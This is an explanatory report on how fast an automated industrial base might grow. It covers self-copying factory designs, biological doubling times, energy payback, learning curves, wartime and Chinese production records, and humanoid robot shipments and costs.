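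The plan also shows that a self-expanding base must outgrow a single shed. The Autofacs would build a steel mill to make their own steel, and the designer guesses that a mill must melt at least a cubic metre at a time to hold its heat. One such mill could supply 15,000 Autofacs.

### Simple machines instead of humanoid robots

Both Metzger's industry and the Autofac rely on robots that can do many jobs. The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Toward deep automation* that advanced factories would have little use for humanoid robots, because they are expensive, clumsy and slow. In mass production, simpler machines already do most of the work, each repeating one motion.

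Drexler compares two ways to make a product that takes 1,000 motions. A factory could buy 1,000 general-purpose robots, each of which makes whole products by itself, or it could pass the products along a chain of 1,000 devices that perform one motion each. If a simple device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and moves ten times as fast, the chain makes ten times as many products with equipment that costs a hundredth as much. That is 1,000 times the output for the same money spent on equipment. Drexler chose these numbers as an illustration and presents no measurements of real factories.

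Engineers must design every device in the chain, and designing them is worthwhile only for products made in large numbers. Drexler expects AI to remove much of this burden by designing machines that standard tools can make. He thinks AI that designs production equipment matters more than AI that controls robots.

Specialised machines suit a large industrial base better than a small seed. Each one adds its own parts to the list of things the base must be able to make. A seed that builds only one copy of itself a year would also leave most of its specialised machines idle. Designers therefore have reason to start with a few versatile machines and add faster, specialised ones as the base grows, even though the first generations will be slow.

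### Printing motors and electronics

Ellery, a space roboticist at Carleton University, has tried to simplify the versatile machines themselves. *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* starts from the RepRap, a 3D printer that can print its own plastic parts. It can't make its metal rods, motors, sensors or electronics, and it can't assemble a copy of itself. Ellery argues that motors are the most important missing part, because printers, lathes, pumps, excavators and robot arms all consist largely of motors and the structures around them. A printer that could make a complete motor with its controls could, in principle, make almost any machine.

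His group has made some of the pieces. Its first motor used wires that shrink when heated, but the printed plastic parts rubbed against each other too much. A version in aluminium and steel worked, though it could turn only about once a second. The group then moved to an ordinary electric motor. By 2018 it had printed a rotor, the part that turns, from plastic filled with iron powder. It had also made flat coils to replace wound wire, using photolithography, a method of etching patterns with light, but had not yet combined the coils with the rotor. The printed stator, the fixed part whose magnetic field turns the rotor, was too weak to move it. Even with 900 turns of wire, its field was only about six times as strong as the Earth's.

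For electronics, Ellery proposes vacuum tubes, which early computers used before transistors. They need only glass, tungsten, nickel and a few other materials, and they can last a long time. One tube in a BBC transmitter ran for 232,592 hours between 1935 and 1961. Ellery's group built a circuit of two artificial neurons that steered a small robot around obstacles, which shows that very simple circuits can handle some tasks. But the group had not printed a vacuum tube, and Ellery considered this part of the work less advanced than the motors.

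Vacuum tubes would be a poor substitute for chips in an automated economy. Colossus, the wartime codebreaking computer, used 2,400 tubes, while modern AI models have billions of connections between artificial neurons. A factory that ran on tubes could control its motors and avoid obstacles, but AI capable of replacing skilled workers would have to run on chips somewhere else. The factory could make its own machines but would still depend on outsiders for most of its intelligence.

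### Chips and precision parts

Chips are hard to make because nearly every step needs equipment with few other uses. Ellery estimates that a modern chip plant costs around $10 billion and uses about 30 physical and chemical processes, each with its own materials. He rules out such a plant for a small self-copying factory. A steelworks is also large, but the rest of the base needs steel in bulk. A small base needs only a few kilograms of chips, so a plant that makes them could easily outweigh everything it supplies.

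NASA's team included a chip plant, Ellery wants to avoid chips, and the Autofac would keep buying them. Metzger and colleagues would import chips until the fourth generation of machines had built chip-printing equipment, which they expect robots to do as easily as people do on Earth. They would accept chips with fewer transistors than the best made on Earth, and a single laboratory could supply the whole Moon. Importing chips first and making them later is the most reasonable of the four approaches for a growing base, because a chip plant becomes easier to justify as more machines share it, but it makes the plan depend on chipmaking, one of the hardest things industry does.

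Precision parts such as ball bearings raise another difficulty, because errors can build up from copy to copy. If each lathe were 10% less accurate than the one that made it, the tenth generation would be only about a third as accurate as the first. Machine builders solved a similar problem between about 1750 and 1840 by developing ways to make accurate tools with less accurate ones, starting from handmade equipment. A self-copying factory would need such methods in every generation, along with instruments good enough to detect the errors.

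Closure is usually measured by mass, which understates these difficulties. A factory that makes 98% of its own mass may still be unable to do most of the difficult work. One reader of the Autofac proposal made this point about its kilogram of bought parts, and the designer agreed that these are far more valuable per kilogram than the steel. If the bought parts took as much work to make as the rest of the machine, the Autofac would have 98% closure by mass but only 50% by work.

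### What engineers have built

NASA's team proposed testing self-copying machines in four phases, which are still a useful measure of progress. In Phase A, a robot assembles a copy of itself from ready-made parts, and the copy then assembles another. In Phase B, the robot also makes other products. In Phase C, it must make every part itself from metal bars, sheets and similar stock. In Phase D, it starts from raw minerals.

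Engineers have reached Phase A only under very simple conditions. A group led by Gregory Chirikjian built Lego robots that assembled other robots from a small number of modules, seven in the simplest case. The robots navigated by following lines on a flat floor. UBTECH's humanoid robot plant in Liuzhou operates on a far larger scale, but it still uses human workers.

No known system has completed Phase C. Its pieces exist separately: computer-controlled machine tools that cut parts from metal, printers that make their own plastic parts, and Ellery's unfinished motors. For Phase D on the Moon, Metzger and colleagues report that NASA and its partners tested excavators and equipment for extracting oxygen on Mauna Kea, a volcano in Hawaii, in 2008 and 2010. The more complex chemical plants, the lunar chip plant and the factories that would combine them existed only as designs.

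### Cost, reliability and speed

NASA's team found no fundamental or logical reason why a factory could not achieve complete closure, and later researchers have not found one either. Existing industry supports this conclusion, since it already makes all of its own machines with human help. The designs leave uncertain how small such a system could be and whether it could run without people.

These designs include little information about cost. Metzger and colleagues put the launch cost of 12 tonnes at about $0.5 billion, but that covers only the trip to low Earth orbit. It excludes developing the machines and paying people to operate them from Earth, which could easily cost more than the launches. The Autofac's designer could get a better test of the economics by selling custom metal parts made by the first machine. If it could not earn more than its inputs cost, there would be little reason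 to build a second one except as an experiment.

Reliability is also unknown. If a factory has 10,000 components and each fails on average once in ten years, something breaks nearly three times a day. Technicians would handle these failures routinely, but an unattended factory on the Moon would have to find each fault, make the spare part and fit it. Repairs use machine time that could otherwise go to growth, and if they used all of that time, the factory would stop expanding even with complete closure. Metzger and colleagues allow for breakdowns by assuming that most machines retire after one generation, which is cautious but doesn't provide an estimate of how often they would fail.

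Estimates of speed vary the most. At five weeks per copy, one machine would become about a thousand in a year, which is how long a government might need to agree on a response, while a factory built to the NASA design, at two calendar years per copy, would still be making its first. Neither figure comes from a working system. Binder's estimates use data from real factories and are a better guide to how fast a large industrial base could grow. Completing Phase C on Earth would give the first direct measurement of copying speed. It would require a workshop to turn metal stock into a working copy of itself that could do the same.

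## Living organisms and physical limits as guides to top speed

Since nobody has measured how long a factory takes to copy itself, the best-measured examples of self-copying are living organisms. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats them as a proof of concept that industrial growth could peak at doubling times of days or weeks. Binder calculates a much longer doubling time, about a year, for existing production methods.

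| Organism | Doubling time in good conditions | Grows on |
|---|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens*, a bacterium | About 10 minutes | Nutrient broth |
| *E. coli* | 20 minutes | Nutrient broth |
| Fastest algae and cyanobacteria | About 2 hours | Light, carbon dioxide, dissolved minerals |
| Fruit flies | 1 to 3 days | Yeast and rotting fruit |
| Fastest duckweeds, small floating plants | Under 2 days | Light, carbon dioxide, dissolved minerals |
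| Rats | About 6 weeks | Grain and other food |

The bacterial times come from Asimov Press' *Breaking the Speed Limit on Cell Division*. They are close to the shortest time possible for any bacterium, which *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025) puts at about 500 seconds.

In a note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar look at animals with brains rather than bacteria, which they consider too simple to build up to complex machines. At 29°C a fruit fly grows from egg to adult in seven days, and a female then lays up to 100 eggs a day. If every egg survived, the population would double about once a day. Davidson and Hadshar offer rats as a more cautious comparison, because flies are weak and not very clever.

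These speeds never last. At one doubling a day, a population that started with two one-milligram flies would outweigh a year of world steel production after two months, but flies run out of food long before that.

The research organisation Epoch AI accepts that the animals prove fast doubling is physically possible, but in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) it calls the analogy weak evidence on its own, because each side can choose the comparison that suits it. Someone who expected slow growth could pick oak trees, for example.

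### What organisms don't have to make

A bacterium in broth receives sugars and amino acids ready-made, much as an assembly plant receives finished parts. Algae and duckweed are a fairer comparison for an industrial base that starts from ore and sunlight, because they build themselves from raw materials. Even they depend on nutrients in the water, and according to ZME Science, duckweed grows especially fast where nitrogen and phosphate are plentiful.

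Organisms also make very few products. A colony of rats produces more rats, while an industrial base has to produce steel, motors, chips and thousands of other things, many of them at temperatures that would kill any cell. Nothing like algae could run an economy. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, on energy, points out that algae cannot generate electricity, hold up a large structure or send power over long distances.

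On the other hand, evolution selected organisms for surviving hunger, predators and disease, not for industrial growth, and it could only modify what already existed. Engineers can plan ahead, start again from scratch and use furnaces. *How quickly can a bacterium grow?* (Trafton, 2013) reports on work by the physicist Jeremy England which suggests that even bacteria could grow dramatically faster without breaking the second law of thermodynamics. Machines might therefore beat the rat's six weeks, though they aren't sure to match it.

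Bacteria grow so fast because they use energy quickly, not because their cells take unusually little energy to make. The figures in *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* imply that, when energy is scarce, bacteria need about 10 megajoules to make a kilogram of new cells, compared with about 13 for a kilogram of steel. If they needed the same 10 megajoules at top speed, a kilogram of bacteria would consume about 14 kilowatts. An aluminium smelting pot that Binder describes uses only about 10 watts per kilogram of its own weight.

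### Why small machines are faster

The size argument behind the Autofac, the one-metre machine shop, applies to machines in general. If a machine of length *L* has parts that move at speed *v*, the material it can handle per second grows with *L*² · *v* and its mass grows with *L*³. The time it needs to handle its own mass is therefore proportional to *L*/*v*. Small objects also have more surface area for their weight, so they can take in materials and give off heat faster.

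Freitas and Merkle plotted replication time against mass for 126 species and nine artificial systems, some built and some only proposed. With time in seconds and mass in kilograms, the trend is

*t* = 1.78 × 10⁷ · *M*^(1/4)

This trend gives a little under an hour for a bacterium, six or seven days for a fruit fly and ten years for something that weighs 100 tonnes. NASA's 100-tonne lunar factory was supposed to copy itself in two calendar years, about five times faster than the trend. The 50 kg Autofac was supposed to take five weeks, about fifteen times faster than the year and a half the trend gives for its mass. The trend is not a physical law, but it is a reason to be wary of the Autofac's five weeks.

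The formula does not apply to a whole economy. Everything people have built weighs about 1.1 trillion tonnes. The formula gives a replication time of more than 3,000 years for that mass, but industry has grown far faster. An economy is more like a population of animals than a single animal, because its many machines work at the same time.

### Energy payback

The payback time of the power supply, like that of any other industry, limits how fast the whole economy can grow. A power plant's payback time is how long it takes to generate as much energy as was used to build it.

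Take a square metre of an ordinary solar panel at a sunny site, where sunlight averages 200 watts over day and night. If the panel converts a fifth of this, and dust, heat and wiring waste a fifth of the result, it delivers 32 watts, or about 1,000 megajoules a year. By Binder's estimate, today's large solar plants take 1.57 years to repay their energy. Each square metre, with its share of the equipment around it, must then take about 1,600 megajoules to make. A field of 1,000 such panels generates enough in a year to make about 640 more:

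maximum growth rate = 1 / 1.57 = 0.64 a year

The field cannot double in less than 13 months, even if energy is the only constraint. Other estimates put the energy payback time of present-day power plants closer to one year, which would allow doubling in about eight months.

Binder also applies his case for cheap, short-lived equipment to solar panels. Most of the material in a modern panel is there to help it last 25 years outdoors, so he designs one that lasts a year. It is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, with two very thin layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal. Machines would unroll it and staple it to the ground. A square metre takes 4.1 megajoules to make and delivers 40 watts, so it generates the energy used to make it in 1.2 days. Including cables, converters, batteries for the night and a 1,000 km power line raises this to 10.4 days. If factories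 could make every material with the least energy that chemistry allows, the time for the whole system would fall to 3.4 days.

The factories that make all this also take energy to build, and fast growth leaves them little time to repay it. When an economy grows at a rate *g*, the average age of its equipment is about 1/*g*, so at 10% a day the average machine has worked for only ten days. The aluminium pot needs 16 days to pass through as much energy as its builders put into it. Adding up such figures for all 36 processes involved, Binder gets

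*g* · (10.4 + 154 · *g*) = 1

with *g* measured per day. The 154 represents the energy in the factories, which weighs more heavily the faster they multiply. The solution is *g* = 0.054, a doubling time of 13 days, and construction lags lengthen it to 16. If a legislature took three months to pass a law, the power supply could be about 50 times as large by the end as at the start.

The design depends on several things that nobody has shown to work at scale. One catalyst in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests but would need to last a year. Binder also used Claude to size the factories and estimate how long they would take to build. With factories as capital-intensive as today's, the doubling time would be 32 days. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at around 100 terawatts, five times humanity's present energy use, although seawater contains more iodine and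 other panel designs might avoid caesium.

A bigger difficulty is that cheap power speeds up only one part of the economy. If energy were free but all other industries stayed as they are, growth in Binder's model without offices would rise from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year. The doubling time would fall only from about seven months to five and a half, because steel and machine tools would then limit growth. For the whole economy to double in weeks, engineers would have to redesign every other slow industry as drastically as the solar panel. Binder thinks mining and smelting could keep up, but is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips.

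### Transport and heat

Materials move only about a thousandth of a millimetre inside a bacterium, but an industrial base has to move them between mines, smelters and factories. This takes little energy, since carrying a kilogram of steel 1,000 km by rail uses about 0.3 megajoules. Electricity takes more resources to move because the lines need metal. Without batteries, the payback time of Binder's solar power system is 1.7 days if customers use the power on site and 43 days if they are 3,000 km away.

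Growth also depends on transport time, because materials are moved two or three times before they become part of a working system. Binder finds that even if each move took 12 days, the solar-based system could still double within about a month. Slow freight alone would therefore not slow growth to a pace that governments are used to.

Heat limits how large an industrial base on Earth can get more than how fast it can grow. The planet absorbs 120,000 terawatts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back to space. Power from nuclear plants, or from solar collectors in orbit, adds to what it must radiate. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so an extra 1% (1,200 terawatts) would warm the surface by roughly 0.7°C, and an extra 10% by about 7°C, before any climate feedback. Humanity's energy use would reach the 1% level after six doublings and the 10% level after nine. Solar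 panels on the ground add much less heat, since most of the sunlight they use would have warmed the ground anyway.

### Learning curves

Industries' costs usually fall as they produce more. Halving the cost of robots and factories would double the growth rate, and Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this halving would take between one and five doublings in the number of robots.

Davidson and Hadshar's evidence comes mostly from industries other than robotics. To halve its costs, a hardware industry has had to double its production 1 to 2.5 times, a chemical industry 1 to 10 times, and an energy industry 2 to 10 times. They admit that they have no trustworthy data on robots. Their one figure for robots, a single doubling, comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which did not publish its raw data. Their figure for the whole economy, three doublings, is not really comparable because it measures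 cumulative research spending instead of units produced.

Even the price record for solar panels, one of the best documented, is less exact than it looks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the price falls about 20% with each doubling of installed capacity, which halves it in about three doublings. It also reports that the price has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 while capacity grew more than 100,000-fold. Taken at face value, those figures imply a fall of about 27% per doubling, which would halve the price in just over two doublings.

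Such differences matter a great deal over many doublings. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that the Earth could support 10¹⁴ humanoid robots, running on 5% of its sunlight. Factories have built fewer than 100,000 so far, so production could grow a billionfold. But robots need mines, power stations and factories, which already exist on a large scale and have much less room to grow. Humanity's energy use could rise only about 500-fold before it reached the same 5%. Starting from a doubling time of one year, the final doubling times would be:

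| Doublings needed to halve costs | Counting humanoid robots | Counting all energy use |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 days | 3.5 months |
| 3 | 9 hours | 6 to 7 weeks |
| 1 | 0.03 seconds | 18 hours |

A time of 0.03 seconds is impossible, so the curve must flatten somewhere. The second column of times is a better guide because robots are only a small part of the capital that has to multiply. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that factories or infrastructure with a slower learning curve could hold everything else back, and the energy industry's range of 2 to 10 suggests that energy might.

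Physical limits will also stop some costs from falling. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that the chemistry requires, and decades of work have barely lowered that ratio. Most further gains would have to come from using less material, as in Binder's film.

### Molecular manufacturing and gray goo

The smallest possible machines would build things molecule by molecule, a form of nanotechnology called molecular manufacturing. Forethought treats it as the last stage of an industrial explosion. Drexler analysed possible designs in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that the laws of chemistry rule out a general-purpose machine of this kind, but Drexler and others disagreed. Nobody has built one. Cells show that molecular machinery can copy itself, but not that it can make whatever an engineer wants.

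Even if nanotechnology worked, it would still need energy. Binder expects that a nanotechnological economy that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would take weeks to double, like his solar design. If the economy could do everything locally, he cannot rule out a doubling time of several days.

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined a tiny machine that copied itself every 1,000 seconds, about half the speed of the fastest bacteria. After ten hours there would be 68 billion of them, and within two days they would outweigh the Earth, if the chemicals lasted. He called the danger that such machines might escape and consume the living world "gray goo", and the press made the term famous.

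By 2004 Drexler regretted the term. That year he and Chris Phoenix argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that useful production doesn't require machines that can survive and multiply on their own. A desktop factory with specialised machines fixed in place would be simpler and more efficient, and it could not survive and spread in the wild because it would depend on outside power and prepared chemicals. The same year, Britain's Royal Society judged self-replicating machines too distant a prospect to concern regulators.

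An accident of this kind looks unlikely, since someone would have to give the machines the ability to find their own fuel and materials. Someone could still do so on purpose, and Drexler considers arms control a far more important problem than accidents. The safeguard in his desktop factory is its low closure, meaning that it depends on outside suppliers. An owner who wanted to expand faster than those suppliers could deliver would have a reason to remove that dependence.

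## Records of fast industrial growth, and today's robots

A few industries have doubled their output in about a year, the pace that Binder calculates for a fully automated economy. American aircraft factories doubled their output about once a year on average from 1940 to 1944, and Chinese solar panel makers took about 15 months at their fastest. Both industries were small parts of economies that grew much more slowly, and both needed human workers. Robots cannot yet replace those workers, although factories are installing more robots every year.

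### American war production

In May 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft a year, several times what American factories were making. Official statistics, rounded here, show what followed:

| Year | Military aircraft | Steel (million tonnes) | Electricity (terawatt-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,000 | 61 | 180 |
| 1941 | 19,000 | 75 | 208 |
| 1942 | 48,000 | 78 | 233 |
| 1943 | 86,000 | 81 | 268 |
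| 1944 | 96,000 | 81 | 280 |
| Average doubling time | 1.0 years | 9.5 years | 6.3 years |

Aircraft output grew fastest at the start, when it doubled in about seven months. At the 1943–44 pace it would have taken six years to double, although the number of aircraft understates growth in those years because factories were switching to heavier bombers.

Aircraft production could grow faster than steel and electricity production because the government took materials and factories away from civilian uses. It stopped civilian car production in February 1942, and carmakers switched their plants to making tanks, engines and aircraft. An economy can make this shift only once, and after that weapons production can grow only about as fast as the supply of materials for it.

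Different shortages limited the build-up at different times. Machine tools were scarce first, since every new aircraft or gun factory needed them. Toolmakers tripled their yearly output between 1940 and 1942, to about $1.3 billion, then cut back once the factories were equipped. By late 1942 materials were the main problem, and the government began to ration steel, copper and aluminium among its programmes. Workers then became scarce, as the number of unemployed Americans fell from about eight million in 1940 to fewer than one million in 1944.

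Construction of Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, began in the spring of 1941, but the plant didn't reach its planned rate of one bomber an hour until 1944. Ford struggled to hire and house enough workers, and it had to keep changing its tooling as the bomber's design changed. Shipyards did better with a design that stayed nearly the same. The first Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, took 244 days to build, but by 1943 a typical one took about 40.

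Synthetic rubber had almost no existing industry to convert. Building one took four years, even with massive government funding, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI. Output grew 4.65-fold a year over that period, doubling every five to six months, but it started from almost nothing.

The war is a poor test of Binder's estimate that an automated economy could double its electricity supply in about four years. American electricity generation rose by 55% in four years, but much of the country's output was weapons, which can't be used to produce more goods. A country trying to expand its industry would have built power stations and machine tools instead.

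### China since 2000

China's growth lasted longer and included the materials and energy that other industries need. These are rounded figures from its official and industry statistics:

| Yearly output | 2000 | 2005 | 2010 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel (million tonnes) | 129 | 356 | 639 | 1,065 | 1,005 |
| Electricity (terawatt-hours) | 1,360 | 2,500 | 4,210 | 7,780 | 10,090 |
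| Solar panels (gigawatts) | negligible | negligible | 11 | 125 | 588 |

China's steel output doubled every 3.4 years between 2000 and 2005. In the 2010s its doubling time was almost 14 years, and by 2024 output was falling. China had plenty of workers, because millions of people were leaving farms for cities, and it imported the iron ore it lacked, mostly from Australia and Brazil. The boom ended because construction, the main source of demand, slowed and left steelmakers with little reason to expand.

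Solar panels show how quickly a new shortage can appear. Makers produced 125 gigawatts of panels in 2020, 182 in 2021, 289 in 2022 and 499 in 2023, an average doubling time of 18 months. During this period they ran short of polysilicon, the purified silicon in the panels, because a polysilicon plant takes longer to build than a panel factory. The price of polysilicon rose several-fold. New plants ended the shortage in 2023, and panels soon became so cheap that many makers lost money. Panel output grew by only 18% in 2024.

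Electricity is the best of these measures for the size of a whole industrial base, and it took about six years to double in China's fastest decade. That is three to six times as long as Binder's estimates of one to two years for an automated economy. China was then investing around 40% of its output, roughly twice the American share, but much of this went into housing and roads, which don't make machines. So China's record doesn't refute Binder's estimates, but no large economy has grown nearly that fast.

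### How quickly a factory can go up

Tesla says its Shanghai car plant took 168 days to build. These were working days, so the figure agrees with the eight months that Denain and Rivière give from groundbreaking to trial production. Shanghai's government provided land and permits quickly, Chinese banks lent the money, and Tesla copied a production line it already ran in California. Most parts came from abroad at first, so the plant could start before local suppliers were ready.

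Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China would probably take six to nine months to build with no limit on spending, though 10 to 12 months is usual. Western countries generally need two years or more. Converting an existing plant can be much quicker there. Ford refitted a 3-million-square-foot factory in Louisville for electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months.

Some AI data centres have gone up even faster. Elon Musk's company xAI says it assembled its first supercomputer in Memphis, with 100,000 Nvidia chips, in 122 days in 2024. The company moved into an empty appliance factory and bought finished chips, so most of the industrial work had already happened elsewhere. Electricity was the limiting factor. The local grid could not supply enough in time, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. The county issued a permit for 15 of them in July 2025, about a year after the computer started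 running. In Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe took about a year to bring the first buildings of a much larger data centre for OpenAI into service, and also installed gas turbines on the site.

The turbines in Memphis are a small example of the problem fast growth creates for governments. The county was deciding whether to allow equipment that was already running and that a large business depended on.

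### Industrial robots

Five million industrial robots were at work in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the latest count from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. At that rate, the number of robots doubles about every eight years. IFR (2026) defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable manipulator with at least three axes of movement, which covers the arms that weld cars but not robot vacuum cleaners.

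Factories installed just over 600,000 robots in 2025. The number in use grew by about 400,000, so roughly a third of the new robots replaced old ones.

Nearly all the recent growth in robot installations has been in China. China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, up from the 295,000 that China Daily (2025) reports for 2024. IFR's *World Robotics 2025 report* (2025) gives a world total of 542,000 for 2024, and installations outside China were just under 250,000 in both years. China's stock of robots doubled from one million to two million between 2021 and 2024, faster than the country's steel output grew even in its best years.

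IFR forecasts 806,000 installations worldwide in 2029, or growth of 7 to 8% a year. Sales of professional service robots, such as those that move goods around warehouses, are growing faster. They rose 24% in 2025 to almost 250,000, a pace that would double annual sales in a little over three years. Neither growth rate is evidence that robots have started to multiply as they would in an industrial explosion.

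### Humanoid robots: deliveries and targets

Estimates of how many humanoid robots companies have shipped differ by a factor of two. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares three counts for the first half of 2026. The market research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 worldwide, its competitor Counterpoint counted more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) puts China's shipments at more than 40,000, according to the head of a Chinese industry body.

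The figures for 2025 also differ. TechNode (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Omdia that about 13,000 humanoids were shipped, while Interact Analysis counts more than 20,000 produced. Denain and Rivière estimate about 16,000. Some of the gap may come from robots that makers had built but not yet sold, and from different views on whether a machine with two arms and wheels is a humanoid.

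Targets and forecasts are often much higher than deliveries:

| | Delivered or produced | Target or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| World, 2026 | Over 38,000 by the end of September | 50,000 or more (Counterpoint); 90,000 (Bank of America) |
| UBTECH, 2026 | About 4,000 of all models by the end of September | 5,000 of its Walker S factory models |
| Agility Robotics' RoboFab plant in the US | 150 to 500 a year | 10,000 a year |

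The delivery figures in the first two rows come from Counterpoint Research (2026) and, for the third quarter, from ITHome's report of Counterpoint's data, *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). The Bank of America forecast is from Fortune (2026), and the RoboFab figures are from Denain and Rivière.

Humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 were nearly four times those of a year earlier, a doubling time of about six months. In the third quarter they passed 16,000, up from an average of about 11,000 a quarter in the first half, so the doubling time had lengthened to about eight months. Denain and Rivière warn against extending this trend, because the numbers are still tiny and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. If shipments kept doubling every six months, makers would produce about 75 million humanoids in 2031.

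Few of these robots are used in manufacturing. According to Counterpoint Research, more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research or the collection of training data. About 4,000 went to manufacturing (13%) and warehouses (5%). In December 2026, ITHome reported Counterpoint's view that factory and warehouse projects were still at the proof-of-concept stage and that most of the growth came from places such as theme parks and shops.

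### What a humanoid costs

Binder's growth estimates assume that a humanoid robot costs $30,000. The parts alone for a Chinese-made one cost $35,000 in 2025, according to Bank of America estimates in Fortune, and Western companies spend $90,000 to $100,000 to build each pilot robot. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* gives a wider range for parts, from $30,000 to $150,000. Unitree sells a child-sized robot for around $13,500, but it is smaller than the machines that companies are testing in factories.

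The bank expects the parts to cost less than $17,000 by 2030, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell its full-size Optimus for $20,000. According to McKinsey, suppliers won't build dedicated production lines until more people buy humanoids, and few people will buy them until they are cheaper. A jump in the robots' usefulness would probably solve this problem, since customers would then place large orders even at today's prices. Chinese makers of four-legged robots have already cut prices to more than 90% below those of the American company Boston Dynamics, according to Denain and Rivière, and the cheapest models now sell for about $1,600.

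### How well AI controls robots

Industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, as Binder points out, but engineers had to program every motion in advance. AI models can now control robots as they fold laundry or assemble cardboard boxes. Whether these robots are useful in a factory depends mainly on how often they fail.

The best published figure comes from Generalist, a company that sells the technology. It says that its GEN-1 model succeeds 99% of the time on average at simple physical tasks, compared with 64% for earlier models. It says the model works about three times as fast as the previous best and needs only an hour of robot data per task to reach this level. The company admits that GEN-1 cannot solve every task and, as The Robot Report notes, that some tasks need a success rate above 99% to be useful.

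Manufacturing is full of such tasks. A robot that repeats a one-minute job around the clock would fail about 14 times a day at a 99% success rate. If a product took 100 steps and each had an independent 1% chance of failure, only 37% of products would be made without an error. This is tolerable if the robot detects its mistakes and tries again, but someone has to deal with the ones it misses.

The evidence for high success rates is also thin. Arkhangelskiy, who introduced the open robot benchmark PhAIL, observes that real-world tests of these models typically use 25 trials or fewer and almost never report confidence intervals. A robot that fails one time in nine still has about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 25 trials. PhAIL records how long each success takes and compares the robot with a person operating the same arm by remote control. This is more useful to a factory owner, because a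 robot that always succeeds but takes ten times as long as a person may not be worth its cost.

A few AI-controlled robots do regular factory work. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) describes eight robots from the Chinese company AgiBot that load, unload and move materials in a working plant. They position items to within a millimetre and reportedly tell good products from defective ones with 100% success. These figures appear to come from AgiBot itself, and handling materials is one of the easier factory jobs.

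### Factories that run without staff

Some factories already work for long periods with nobody on the floor. The Japanese company FANUC has used robots to make other robots since the early 2000s, reportedly for up to 30 days at a time without supervision. Xiaomi says its phone factory in Beijing runs around the clock with almost no production workers. Both plants make standard products in large numbers, so engineers can spend years removing the causes of stoppages. In machine shops that make many different parts, automated machines have more often run for hours than for weeks before someone had to step in.

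FANUC's plant is probably the closest to a factory that makes its own machines without people, but it is still far from being one. People design the robots, maintain the equipment and build any new production hall. FANUC also buys important parts from other companies, including many of its reducers, the precision gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy arm. Even with no employees on the shop floor, the plant would still depend on thousands of people at its suppliers.

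The same is true of humanoid factories. Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, or one for every 20 robots made each year if the factory reaches its target. At a much larger scale, Denain and Rivière expect making 10 million humanoids a year to require 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff, or one for every 80 to 250 robots. So final assembly takes little labour per robot. Most of the human work is in the mines, foundries, gear shops and chip plants that supply the parts and materials.

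### How fast robot production could grow

Denain and Rivière ask how many robots the world could make if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. In their main scenario, this happens at the end of 2027, when makers would be producing about 200,000 humanoids a year. They assume that human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion, so robots don't yet help build more robots.

They first look at how much past emergencies sped up production. The doubling times here follow from their figures:

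| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0-fold | 1.7-fold | 16 months |

In these cases yearly growth became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. The same increase for robots would give 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. The range depends on which cases count as comparable, and it leaves out synthetic rubber, where the increase was 4.65-fold, and drones during the war in Ukraine, where it was only about 1.2-fold. Wartime governments could order carmakers to build tanks, while a robot boom might have to rely on high prices to attract factories and suppliers.

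Denain and Rivière then check the parts. Cameras, batteries and bearings are no obstacle, because other industries already use them in enormous quantities. Reducers are. Each humanoid in their calculation needs six planetary reducers, which carry heavy loads at joints such as the thighs, and the world makes about 3 million of these a year:

3 million / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

Cycloidal reducers, another type, give the same limit of 500,000 robots a year, based on a supply of 2 million reducers a year and four per robot. Both limits assume that no other industry uses these reducers. Robots with very dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers or more, which would lower the limit to about 170,000 robots a year or fewer.

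Reducers are much easier to make than chips, since they need no clean rooms and their tolerances are in micrometres rather than nanometres. Denain and Rivière think that under a demand shock, reducer output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Allowing for the time it takes to build factories, they do not expect the high end. They call 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, and think anything above 15 million would take unusual luck. Even growing from 200,000 a year to 5 to 10 million would mean doubling every six to eight months for three years, about as fast as American fighter and tank production grew during the Second World War.

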